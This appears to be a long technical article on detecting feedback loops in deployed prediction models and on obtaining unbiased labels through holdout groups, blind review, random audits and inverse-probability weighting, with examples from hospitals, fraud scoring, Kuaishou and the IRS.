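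More noise makes a loop easier to find but the published predictions worse. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions, using the estimated slope to subtract the feedback. The ordinary error in the outcome had a standard deviation of 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 worked about right. At 0.1 the correction was erratic, and at 1.3 the early predictions were poor and the later ones hardly better.

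The test also assumes that the model scores the same item more than once, as a search engine may do with a result every day. A payment is scored only once, so a marketplace could apply the same noise to all of a merchant's payments for a week, then check whether the noise affects that merchant's scores the following week. It could also regress the recorded labels on the noise to test whether scores influence the labels. But small noise matters only where it changes a decision. It might let through a payment scored at 51%, but not one scored at 90%, so the test would not measure how many of the highest-scoring payments are really fraudulent.

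### Replacing some predictions

Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a more forceful test that overrides the model for some cases. The test divides the range of a feature into bands and assigns each band a fixed prediction, such as "approve" or "refuse". It then swaps the predictions many times, after perhaps 1,000 cases each time. If cases of one kind become more common whenever they receive a certain prediction, the predictions are probably causing the change.

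The test raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs without a loop. It detected nearly all but the weakest artificial loops in data on loans and water quality, but failed on card payments, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. It became less sensitive when the real model handled more of the cases and had already pushed the data into a stable state, so a team should run it soon after launch. A newer test in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses a set number of cases to give a yes-or-no answer on whether predictions change outcomes, and an operator can repeat it as conditions change.

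Deliberately wrong predictions are hard to justify in medicine. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that even random noise may be unacceptable, because clinicians could stop trusting a model that gives similar patients inconsistent predictions. They studied feedback loops by simulation instead.

### Repeated retraining in intensive care

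Their simulation uses a model that predicts death in intensive care. If it wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look correct. The researchers used records of 31,269 stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model flagged a patient who had survived, they changed the label to death with a probability equal to the clinicians' trust in the model.

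In one set of runs, the researchers fixed trust at a value from 0.5 to 0.9, or at 1, which they called blind trust. In another, they set trust equal to one minus the model's false positive rate, the share of true survivors it flagged, to imitate clinicians who notice its mistakes. After each retraining, they reset the threshold to flag a fixed share, typically 20%, of the patients recorded as survivors.

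One performance measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who dies has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. In a logistic regression retrained 50 times, AUC stayed flat while the false positive rate kept rising. This is possible because AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients. Suppose four survivors score 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a patient who dies scores 60. A threshold of 50 flags only the patient who dies. If retraining raises the scores to 30, 45, 55, 65 and 80, in the same order, the AUC doesn't change, but the threshold now also flags two survivors.

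Resetting the threshold did not help, because the records listed earlier false alarms as deaths, much as in the bank-account simulation by Pombal and colleagues. The researchers could detect the rise in the false positive rate only because they tested each model on separate patients whose labels it could not change. A hospital that monitored the false positive rate in its live records would also have missed the rise.

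The problem sometimes shows up in AUC. For random forests, AUC fell so far that a model trained on the first two years and never updated did better than one retrained every year. When the simulated clinicians trusted the model blindly, the false positive rate grew uncontrollably, while lower trust slowed the rise. Letting their trust respond to the model's mistakes helped one kind of model but not the random forest. The random forest's threshold rose during retraining, which reduced its false positives on the original data, so the clinicians trusted it more. Retraining only on the latest year was among the worst policies, although it is often good practice when there is no feedback loop.

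### Damage from successful treatment

These simulations are a worst case in which false alarms come true. A good model can also corrupt its records by helping to prevent the outcomes it predicts. For example, if an identity check scares off a thief, the payment looks harmless. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes how this makes a new score miscalibrated when it replaces the one that prompted the treatment.

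Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data on 130,000 patients. They set each model to catch 90% of deaths and assumed that doctors prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one retraining, specificity, the share of survivors left unflagged, fell from 44% to 27%, and AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The simulation also turned 1% of correctly predicted survivors into deaths, to represent neglect, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole drop. In the version published in 2023, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, specificity fell by 9% to 39% of its original value after one retraining.

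One model can also spoil the labels for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model whose warnings prevented kidney injuries and therefore some deaths, then trained a new model to predict death. When half of the correct warnings prevented an injury, the new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) found milder effects in a study of CHARTwatch, a deployed model that warns of deterioration on the wards of a Toronto hospital. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the 100 consecutive alerts reviewed. In simulations using values based on these observations, each retraining changed AUC by less than 2%, though the changes added up. This is reassuring about a single retraining, but specificity may have changed more than AUC. Continual retraining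 is not always harmful, either. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), a fixed calculator for nausea after surgery triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas a continually retrained one stayed well calibrated.

### Comparing records before and after launch

Adam and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's sensitivity, the share of recorded deaths that it flagged, rises after a hospital starts using it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model, and that it flags 60 of them along with 180 patients who would survive, giving a sensitivity of 60%. If doctors then withhold treatment from flagged patients and 20 of those 180 die, the records contain 120 deaths, 80 of them flagged, and sensitivity rises to 67%.

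In the simulations, the number of new cases needed to detect a loop depended on the model's initial false positive rate and the number of training cases. With 1,000 training cases, the test needed 20 new cases when the initial rate was 20% and 440 when it was 5%. With 100 training cases and an initial rate of 5%, it needed 40 new cases, by which time the false positive rate had reached 25%.

Successful treatment has the opposite effect. If doctors save 20 of the 60 flagged patients who would have died, sensitivity falls to 50% even though the model is no worse. If 20 are saved and 20 other flagged patients die because of the model, there are still 100 deaths, 60 of them flagged. Sensitivity and the death rate are unchanged, but the model has reversed the labels of 40 patients.

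*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) gives a correction for the effect of treatment. In the example where doctors save 20 patients, 40 of the 240 flagged patients die, or 17%. The model flagged 24% of all patients and prevented the deaths of 2% of all patients. Adding 2/24, or about 8%, to 17% gives 25%, the share of flagged patients who would have died without the model. To estimate the reduction in deaths, a hospital must know how often doctors gave the treatment before and after launch and how well the treatment works. The correction fails if sicker patients are more likely to get the treatment for reasons missing from the records.

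The death rate among patients without an alert is a useful check. If the model affects care only through its alerts, it cannot change this rate, so a change suggests another cause, such as a new disease or a different mix of patients.

### What to log and which tests to run

Most of these comparisons depend on records that an organisation cannot reconstruct later. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that Vaid and colleagues recommended tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, since most remedies rely on that information. From the first day, the operator should log:

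- the raw score, any added noise and the published score
- the model version and the threshold
- who saw the score, and when
- the action taken, and how often staff took it before launch
- whether the case got a label, why, and who or what supplied it

A silent trial is a good time to start, because it provides scores and outcomes from before anyone acts on the model. The operator should also keep the original model and a test set from that period. Where the system selects cases by design, as when a marketplace blocks payments, no test is needed to establish that labels are missing. For other routes, the operator can run these comparisons:

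| Comparison | Sign of a loop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later scores or labels against today's noise | A slope more than two standard errors from zero | Equal effects on all cases; effects on scores far from the threshold |
| Sensitivity before and after launch | A change, while outcomes among unflagged cases stay steady | Harm and benefit that cancel out |
| Original and retrained models on the old test set | A higher false positive rate after retraining | Influence already present in the old labels |
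| Labels from reviewers randomly shown or not shown the score | More agreement with the model when reviewers see the score | Actions that change the outcome itself |

None of these signs is conclusive on its own. A retrained model may do worse on old cases because the population has changed, and the old cases may have been influenced too. *The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show how existing warning systems can distort the evaluation of new models. Repeated testing also produces false alarms by chance, two or three a year for a weekly noise test with a cut-off of two standard errors.

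A negative result should come with its margin of error. If the estimated slope is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.03, the true slope could still be about 0.07. Feedback that adds 7% of each score to the next one would eventually raise scores by about 7.5%, which might not matter for search results but could matter for loans. If the standard error were 0.2, the test could miss a slope of 0.4, which would raise scores by two thirds.

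## Choosing a source of outside labels

An organisation that has found a feedback loop, or knows it has one because it blocks payments or refuses loans, needs labels that its model did not shape. It often already has candidates, such as customer complaints, chargebacks or a specialist's opinion, but few pass all three tests for an outside label: every case has a known, non-zero chance of being labelled, the model did not influence the recorded value, and the label measures what matters.

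### Eight sources compared

The cheapest outside labels come from records that a company already receives. *ML Experiments at Sift Science, Part 1* (Paino, 2016) describes two kinds that reach Sift, which scores payments and accounts for other businesses. Customers send in their own verdicts, and chargebacks arrive up to 90 days late. The model can influence both. A shop that rejects an order because of the model's score may report it as fraud without investigating, and chargebacks exist only for payments that somebody allowed.

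With a survey, the organisation decides whom to ask and what to ask about. Yahoo asked 5,400 people to rate 10 songs each, drawn at random from 1,000, so every song had a 1% chance of reaching a given respondent (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022, *KuaiRand*). In a survey of 51 users of the film site MovieLens, the designers instead pooled the recommendations of several algorithms and asked users how much they wanted to see those films (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026, *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*). The users gave the answers themselves, but they were asked only about films that at least one of the algorithms had recommended.

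Laboratory tests are hard for a model to influence once the sample is in the laboratory. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) uses a dataset of 15,806 urinary tract infections in which microbiologists measured resistance to each of four antibiotics. A hospital that relied on patients' recovery would learn only about the drug it had prescribed. However, a laboratory can test only the samples that doctors send.

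In a random audit, a person fully checks cases chosen at random, as tax authorities do with some returns. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes the same for software that writes notes on medical consultations, where an AI judge scores the notes. Clinicians would check a random sample of the notes. If they found more and more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores held steady, the hospital would know that the scores were no longer reliable. The paper proposes tracking these disagreements on a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small departures from the expected rate until a persistent one stands out.

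| Source and example | Known chance of a label? | Value free of the model? | Right measure? | How the model can still leak in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit: tax returns | Yes | If auditors can't see the risk score | Mostly, but auditors miss well-hidden income | Auditors dig deeper into flagged returns |
| Holdout group: pregnant women who get no ASPRE score for pre-eclampsia (a proposal) | Yes | Yes | As good as the recorded outcome | Doctors work out the score anyway, or follow habits it taught them |
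| Outside reports: verdicts from Sift's customers | No, customers choose what to report | Only if they investigate for themselves | Varies by customer | A customer reports as fraud whatever the score led it to reject |
| Later outcomes: chargebacks | No, blocked payments have none | Not if a score triggers an identity check | Misses thefts that nobody disputes | The model decides which payments can produce a chargeback |
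| Survey: Yahoo's random songs | Yes, among people who answer | Mostly, though past recommendations shape taste | Records opinions, not listening | Algorithms choose the items, as with MovieLens |
| Laboratory test: antibiotic resistance | Only if sampling is routine or random | Yes | Yes, for resistance | The model's advice affects who gives a sample |
| Blind expert review: X-ray readers who answer before seeing the AI's finding | If chance picks the cases | If the first answer stands | Limited by the expert's skill | The order of the queue gives the prediction away |
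| Random recommendations: videos on the Kuaishou app | Yes, within the pool of videos | Mostly | Watching is a proxy for interest | The model picks the videos around the random one |

An organisation can often combine two imperfect sources. For instance, a marketplace could release some blocked payments at random, and phone the cardholders as well as waiting for chargebacks. The random release brings in payments that would otherwise have no chance of being sampled, which better measurement can't do. The calls are still useful because random sampling doesn't correct a bad measurement.

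### When only a holdout group will do

A model's prediction doesn't change whether a tumour is present at the time of a scan, so a hospital that doubts its labels can examine the patient again. But many models predict future events, such as a loan default or a pregnancy complication, and organisations use the predictions to prevent those events. Then even a perfect record of what happened is the wrong label, because the organisation needs to know what would have happened without the prediction.

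*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) works through the example of ASPRE, a score that estimates a woman's risk of pre-eclampsia from measurements in early pregnancy. Pre-eclampsia is a disorder involving high blood pressure that endangers mother and baby. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors want to give it only to women who are likely enough to need it.

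Suppose a hospital gives aspirin to 1,000 women with the same measurements. Without aspirin, 100 of them would develop pre-eclampsia. Aspirin prevents 60 of those cases, so the hospital records 40. Checking every woman's blood pressure daily and having three specialists confirm each diagnosis would not change that count, because nobody can tell which of the 960 healthy women aspirin protected. A model retrained on these records will estimate the risk at 4%, when the risk without aspirin is 10%. If the hospital gives aspirin only to women whose predicted risk is above 5%, the next 1,000 such women will not receive it, and 100 will develop pre-eclampsia.

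Let *f*(*x*) be the risk for a patient with features *x* when no score is in use, and *g*(*x*) the risk when doctors act on the score. Doctors need *f* to decide whom to treat, but the ordinary records of a hospital that uses the score reflect *g*. Collecting more of those records only makes the estimate of *g* more precise.

Repeated retraining can also settle on a risk estimate between the treated and untreated risks. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. If the chance of treatment equals the assessed risk *p*, the observed risk is 0.5 − 0.4*p*, which equals *p* at about 36%. The score then matches the records, but such patients get treatment less often than their untreated risk of 50% warrants.

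A holdout group supplies the missing labels. The hospital would choose some women at random and not calculate their ASPRE scores, and doctors would treat them according to best practice without the score. Some would still get aspirin for other reasons. Their outcomes therefore show the risk under ordinary care, which is the right comparison for a hospital deciding what to add to it.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against using patients who had a score but whom doctors left untreated as a substitute, even though such patients already exist. Doctors had reasons for not treating them, and those reasons may be related to the outcome. If doctors withhold aspirin from women with high scores because they think the scores are wrong, and they are usually right, the untreated women will have fewer complications than the treated women would have had without it.

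Inverse-probability weighting can correct for this only if patients of every kind had some chance of going untreated. Chen and colleagues point out that hospitals often apply a strict rule, such as offering extra support after discharge to everyone who scores above 10 on LACE, an index of readmission risk. The data then include no untreated patients with scores above 10 to weight. The hospital could suspend the programme for a few months, but it would have to find other work for the staff who make the follow-up phone calls. If it instead picks at random who gets the calls, the staff stay just as busy, and the patients who are not called form the holdout group.

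The hospital should then keep the two groups separate when it tests the model. If it pools them, it will compare people who fell ill despite treatment with untreated people who stayed well. Chen and colleagues give a formula under which only about a quarter of the pooled AUC reflects comparisons within the untreated group when half the patients are treated. They also propose reweighting the treated patients to resemble untreated ones. In their tests, this method identified the better of two models more reliably than using the holdout group alone.

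Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend withholding a useful score from some people by arguing that the alternatives are worse, because without a holdout group the score becomes inaccurate for everyone. Their argument holds only if the true risks drift enough that the score needs updating and acting on the score changes outcomes. The hospital can keep the original model if risks hardly drift, and it can use ordinary records for updates if the score has no effect on care.

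### Verification bias

In medicine, the most common obstacle is verification bias. Definitive tests are often invasive or expensive, so doctors reserve them for patients who already seem likely to be ill. Researchers who evaluate a cheaper test, or a model, only on those patients get misleading results. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) uses a dataset of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan with a radioactive tracer. Only 471 went on to have coronary angiography, in which doctors thread a catheter towards the heart and X-ray its arteries. Nobody established whether the other 2,217 patients (82.5%) had coronary artery disease.

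The bias can be large. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and that a model flags 80 of them, along with 180 of the 900 healthy patients. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Doctors send 80% of flagged patients for the definitive test but only 10% of the others. Among the tested patients, the model flagged 64 of the 66 who were ill, for an apparent sensitivity of 97%. It correctly left unflagged only 72 of the 216 who were healthy, for an apparent specificity of 33%.

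If the flag alone determined the chance of a test, weighting would correct both figures. Each flagged patient would count as 1.25 and each unflagged one as 10, which would give the correct counts of 80 and 20 ill patients and a sensitivity of 80%. But doctors also respond to a patient's pallor, a worrying blood test or a description of the pain. If those details predict the disease and the hospital did not record them, the weights will be wrong.

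### A heart model that failed on untested patients

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (November 2026) shows how badly this can turn out in a study of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. The first test is an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms, such as a type of heart attack called STEMI, have a characteristic ECG pattern. Another form, unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but its muscle has not died, can occur with a normal ECG. Only angiography can confirm which arteries are blocked.

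The researchers used records from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. These included 2,437 visits where the patient had a cardiac catheterisation within 10 days, and 65,854 where the patient had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test. The researchers further trained three large ECG models, using only the catheterised patients, to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. Patients got one of these treatments after 33% of the visits that were followed by catheterisation.

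Among catheterised patients, the three models did well, with AUCs from 0.740 to 0.770. Untested patients had no angiogram to check against, so the researchers used a later outcome that exists for everyone, which was whether the patient had a major adverse cardiovascular event within 30 days. Such an event followed 12.7% of untested visits. Measured against this outcome, the models' AUCs for untested patients were between 0.381 and 0.478. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so patients who went on to have an event tended to get lower risk scores than those who did not.

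To find out why, the researchers trained further models on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had angiography. Each model learned to predict a different form of the syndrome. The researchers then applied these models to the American patients. The table gives the AUCs.

| What the model learned to predict | Stent or bypass, catheterised patients | 30-day events, untested patients | 30-day deaths, untested patients |
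|---|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (three models) | 0.740–0.770 | 0.381–0.478 | 0.387–0.442 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 | 0.682 |
| STEMI | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.676 |
| NSTEMI, a heart attack without the STEMI pattern | 0.626 | 0.680 | 0.654 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 | 0.332 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 | 0.523 |

The models for heart attacks still worked on untested patients, but the one for unstable angina ranked them in reverse order of risk. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth with its lowest scores had an event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with its highest scores. The model for any acute coronary syndrome had learned both patterns, which largely cancelled each other out.

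This happens because doctors rarely order an angiogram for someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have a disease the ECG cannot show, and that doctors, guided by symptoms and blood tests, order angiograms for 90 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Half of the tested patients are then ill, compared with 10 of the 820 untested ones, or 1.2%. A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG means a 50% risk, which is correct for those patients but far too high for the rest.

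The study also simulated the usual repair. Weights based on the ECG alone left the AUC among untested patients unchanged at 0.378. Weights based on the true testing probabilities, which also depended on the other signs, raised it to 0.638. A hospital seldom knows those probabilities, but it does if it has chosen some of the patients by lottery. Training only on disease that the ECG can show also gave 0.638 without weights, although the predicted probabilities were less accurate.

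The reversal on real patients is less clear-cut than the simulation. Thirty-day events are an imperfect proxy for a missed diagnosis, because people can have them for other reasons and a missed case may cause none. The three models were also tested against a different outcome in each group, which may explain part of the drop. The unstable-angina model scored only 0.402 for 30-day events among catheterised patients, so selection for testing cannot be its only problem. Even so, the three models trained to predict stents or bypass surgery looked useful among catheterised patients, and only the results for untested patients showed that a hospital should not rely on them in its emergency department.

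Few hospitals could justify giving an angiogram to a randomly chosen patient. They can instead follow up everyone for deaths and later heart attacks, or offer a less invasive test to a random sample. Once doctors act on the model, however, it will influence those later outcomes too, and the hospital will need a holdout group.

### Reviewers who have seen the model's answer

When no later outcome or laboratory test is available, organisations ask people to judge. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which GPT-4's suggestions doubled crowdworkers' agreement with it, also shows how hard the influence is to notice afterwards. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five annotators chose rose from 8% when they worked unaided to 38% when the form highlighted its choices in advance. A manager who took agreement between annotators as a sign of quality would have preferred the contaminated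 labels. Questions testing whether annotators understood the task did not expose the problem either, since the rate at which annotators failed them did not change significantly. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not help.

The effect on conclusions can be just as large. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 19 excerpts about vaccination, while unaided annotators found it in four.

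AI suggestions can sway specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The AI was simulated and wrong more often than a good product would be, so the size of the effect may be different in a clinic.

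In a smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's marks and once without. When the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience evidently helps, but each group had few readings and the mammography result points the other way, so it would be unwise to skip blinding because the reviewers are senior.

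Paying annotators more for good work doesn't seem to help much. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected an AI's labels for tables of emissions data. They showed a weak tendency to underreport errors to save themselves work, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The quality of the first three suggestions also didn't affect how they handled the next seven, so seeing the AI make mistakes may not be enough to make people more careful.

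Collecting the human judgment before showing the AI's output does work. In a 2025 study of X-ray reading, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave one answer before they saw any AI feedback and another afterwards. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong (9.6 points among students). The first answer can serve as an outside label because the AI's finding on that scan cannot have affected it. The change between the two answers measures how much the AI sways people.

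A reviewer's first answer may miss something that the AI found, so if the AI is good, a label stream that keeps first answers will contain more mistakes than one that keeps final answers. But those mistakes are not biased towards the model, and a second independent reviewer will catch many of them. Mistakes copied from the model would make it look better than it is, however many reviewers repeated them.

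These results suggest some rules for blind review:

- Draw cases at random from the whole population, and mix flagged cases with unflagged ones. If reviewers see only flagged cases, the queue itself tells them what the model predicted.
- Remove highlighted regions and pre-filled fields as well as the score. Shuffle the queue, and hide any action that the organisation has already taken, such as a block on the account.
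- Collect every judgment that will become a label before revealing anything. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee radiologists who had put a breast image in the right category still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.
- Lock the first answer and store it separately from the final one. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for answers that went from right to wrong.
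- Give a second reviewer the same case without the first reviewer's answer, and send disagreements to a third who has seen neither answer nor the model's.

Some evidence, such as a forged document, could mislead both the model and a blinded reviewer. In those cases, the reviewer also needs evidence that the model did not have.

### Random videos on Kuaishou

Recommender systems are an unusually good place to collect outside labels, because showing someone a dull video does little harm. For 17 days in April and May 2022, the Chinese video app Kuaishou occasionally replaced one video in a user's list of recommendations with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The company chose which lists to alter at random, with a fixed probability that it keeps secret, and users did not know about the replacements. Gao and colleagues published the results as a dataset called KuaiRand, which contains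 1,186,059 random showings to 27,285 people.

In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked how ordinary logs measure the popularity of different kinds of video by comparing them with data on videos picked at random. Both sets of data covered the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. People watched 33.6% of a video on average in the ordinary logs, and 13.3% when the video was picked at random.

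The recommender shows cooking videos mostly to people who like cooking, so its logs record how much those viewers enjoy them. The researchers attributed 73% of the gap to people watching the same video for longer when the recommender had chosen it, and the other 27% to the recommender showing some videos more often than others. A model trained only on the ordinary logs would have little basis for predicting how a video would do with viewers the recommender would not have chosen for it.

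The logs were better at ranking categories than at measuring their levels. Seven of the ten categories with the highest watch time in the ordinary logs were also in the top ten for random videos. The rank correlation across all 38 categories was 0.78 for watch time, but only 0.44 for clicks. A modest amount of random data was enough to correct most of the error in the levels. When the researchers calculated a separate correction for each category from the first nine days and applied it to the next eight, the average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025. A single correction for all categories reduced it to 0.053.

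The comparison is imperfect because a random video and an ordinary one may have appeared at different times of day or in different positions in the list, and the model chose whatever the user watched just before. The model may also have influenced which users are in the dataset. Kuaishou started with more than 200,000 people, but the dataset keeps only those who saw at least 10 random videos. These are probably the app's heavier users, some of whom use it heavily because its recommendations suit them.

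Random showings also test how well a model predicts people's reactions outside its own choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ConAlign*, tested a standard recommender on both kinds of KuaiRand data. Its AUC, calculated within each user, was 0.611 on ordinary recommendations and 0.562 on random ones, so its margin over chance (0.5) was 44% smaller on the random ones. Their model, which learns from both kinds, scored 0.615 on ordinary recommendations and 0.637 on random ones.

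Models can even rank in the wrong order when tested on ordinary logs. Parajuli and colleagues compared 123 versions of recommender models on KuaiRec, another dataset from Kuaishou. It includes a near-complete table of how 1,411 people responded to 3,327 videos, so the recommender had little influence over which responses the table contains. They ranked the models on this table and on a conventional test with ordinary logs, then calculated Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. τ was negative for every test design they tried, from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, the two rankings disagree about roughly 80% of pairs. The best model on the near-complete table never ranked higher than 27th on the logs.

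This is an extreme result, and the study did not isolate the cause. One possible cause is that a conventional test usually counts a recommendation as wrong if the user never saw the video, which rewards models for imitating the old recommender. Others are that KuaiRec's data lack a usable time order and that some of the models treated watch time as a rating. On MovieLens, the rankings agreed weakly, with τ no higher than 0.43. The reference labels there came from the survey in which algorithms had chosen the films, and the researchers note that this may have increased the agreement.

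Kuaishou now permanently inserts random videos at random positions in the feed and uses them, alongside the ordinary logs, to train ConAlign continuously. In a live trial on 10% of traffic, the new system increased daily active users by 0.069% and completed plays by 0.277%, with no clear change in total watch time. The trial compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the random videos and how much from the new model design.

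## Selecting which cases to label

Kuaishou's random videos barely inconvenience its users, but a tax audit takes an examiner's time and can be stressful and expensive for an honest taxpayer. If one case in 100 is fraudulent, an organisation that picks cases uniformly at random will make, on average, 99 fruitless checks for every fraud it finds. Most organisations therefore want to check suspicious cases more often than others, and then correct for the unequal chances of selection.

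### Inverse-probability weighting

Suppose a marketplace processes 1,000,000 payments in a month and its model flags 10,000 of them. The marketplace can afford 1,000 audits. In each audit, an investigator phones the cardholder and, in this example, always learns whether the payment was fraudulent. The marketplace audits 500 randomly chosen flagged payments and 500 randomly chosen unflagged ones. The investigators find 300 frauds among the flagged payments and one among the unflagged.

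The model flagged 300 of these 301 frauds, or 99.7%, but flagged payments were much more likely to be audited. A flagged payment had a 1 in 20 chance of an audit, and an unflagged one had a 1 in 1,980 chance. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each audited case as one divided by its sampling probability. The 300 flagged frauds count as 20 each, or 6,000 in total, and the one unflagged fraud counts as 1,980. The estimated total is therefore 7,980 frauds, of which the model caught 6,000, or about 75%.

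In general, if *yᵢ* is 1 when case *i* is fraudulent and 0 when it isn't, and *pᵢ* is its sampling probability, the estimated number of frauds is

*T̂* = Σ *yᵢ* / *pᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the audited cases. A fraud enters the sum with probability *pᵢ* and adds 1/*pᵢ* when it does, so on average it adds exactly one. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the model is. Statisticians call it the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a paper from 1952. It fails if some frauds have no chance of an audit or if the organisation doesn't know the probabilities, so the operator should store each one when drawing the sample.

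An estimate can be far off even when the method is right on average. The estimate of 6,000 flagged frauds has a standard error of about 220. The estimate of 1,980 unflagged frauds comes from a single discovery that counts as 1,980. A count of one has a standard error of about one, so the standard error of this estimate is also about 1,980. If there were 1,980 unflagged frauds, a sample of 500 unflagged payments would contain none of them 37% of the time, and the marketplace would conclude that its model missed nothing. A 95% confidence interval for the number of missed frauds runs from about 50 to 11,000, so the model might catch anywhere from 35% to 99% of fraud. Auditing more flagged payments would hardly narrow this range, since nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged ones.

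### Six ways to spend 1,000 audits

The marketplace could have divided its audits differently. The table compares six designs, assuming that 60% of flagged payments and 0.2% of unflagged ones are fraudulent and that the model can't rank payments any further within each group.

| Design | Flagged and unflagged audits | Frauds found | Standard error, missed frauds | Standard error, all frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
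| Uniform | 10 and 990 | 8 | 1,410 | 2,810 |
| Stratified, equal numbers | 500 and 500 | 301 | 1,980 | 1,990 |
| Stratified, for the best total | 100 and 900 | 62 | 1,470 | 1,550 |
| Proportional to risk | 750 and 250 | 450 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Top 900, plus 100 at random | 901 and 99 | 541 | 4,450 | 8,590 |
| Top 1,000 | 1,000 and 0 | 600 | No estimate | No estimate |

Uniform sampling gives every payment the same chance of an audit. It needs no weights, and in this example it measures missed fraud slightly better than any other design, but it finds only eight frauds. Stratified sampling divides the payments into groups, called strata, and draws a set number at random from each. With risk-proportional sampling, a payment scored at 60% is 300 times as likely to get an audit as one scored at 0.2%. This finds many frauds, but each unflagged fraud it finds counts as about 4,000 when estimating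 missed fraud.

When fraud is rare, the marketplace gets the most precise total by making the sampling probability roughly proportional to the square root of the fraud rate. Payments in a group with 100 times the fraud rate are then 10 times as likely to be audited. This rule is also useful below the threshold. Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged payments have middling scores and a fraud rate of 4%, while the other 950,000 have a rate of 0.04%. If the marketplace gives 150 of its 500 unflagged audits to the first group and 350 to the second, the standard error for missed fraud falls from 1,980 to 1,200. The estimate remains right on average even if the scores are poor, though the grouping then reduces the error less.

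The easiest design to run is to label a fixed share of cases at random, alongside the cases the model chooses. Investigators work from the top of the model's list, and a random draw picks the rest. Nobody has to calculate a separate probability for each case, and the draw works the same way when engineers replace the model. But 100 random audits are far too few to measure rare fraud, as the table shows, so a fixed share works well only if it is large. The best-known example comes from the US tax authority.

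### Random audits at the IRS

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two kinds of audit. Ordinary, or "operational", audits aim to collect unpaid tax from suspicious returns and usually look at specific issues. Research audits, part of the National Research Program, examine nearly every line of returns chosen by stratified random sampling. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study by academics and IRS staff, reports about 15,000 research audits a year.

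The IRS used the research audits to train a risk score called the Discriminant Function, or DIF, which helps decide who gets an ordinary audit. It did not train the score on the results of ordinary audits, so the score did not influence which returns were in its own training data. If the score wrongly rated a kind of return as low risk, few of those returns would get ordinary audits, but the research audits would still include some of them, and the IRS could correct the mistake in the next version.

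In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) trained and tested their models only on 71,900 research audits from 2010 to 2014. They also had 791,900 ordinary audits from 2014 alone, but left them out because the IRS already had reason to suspect the people audited.

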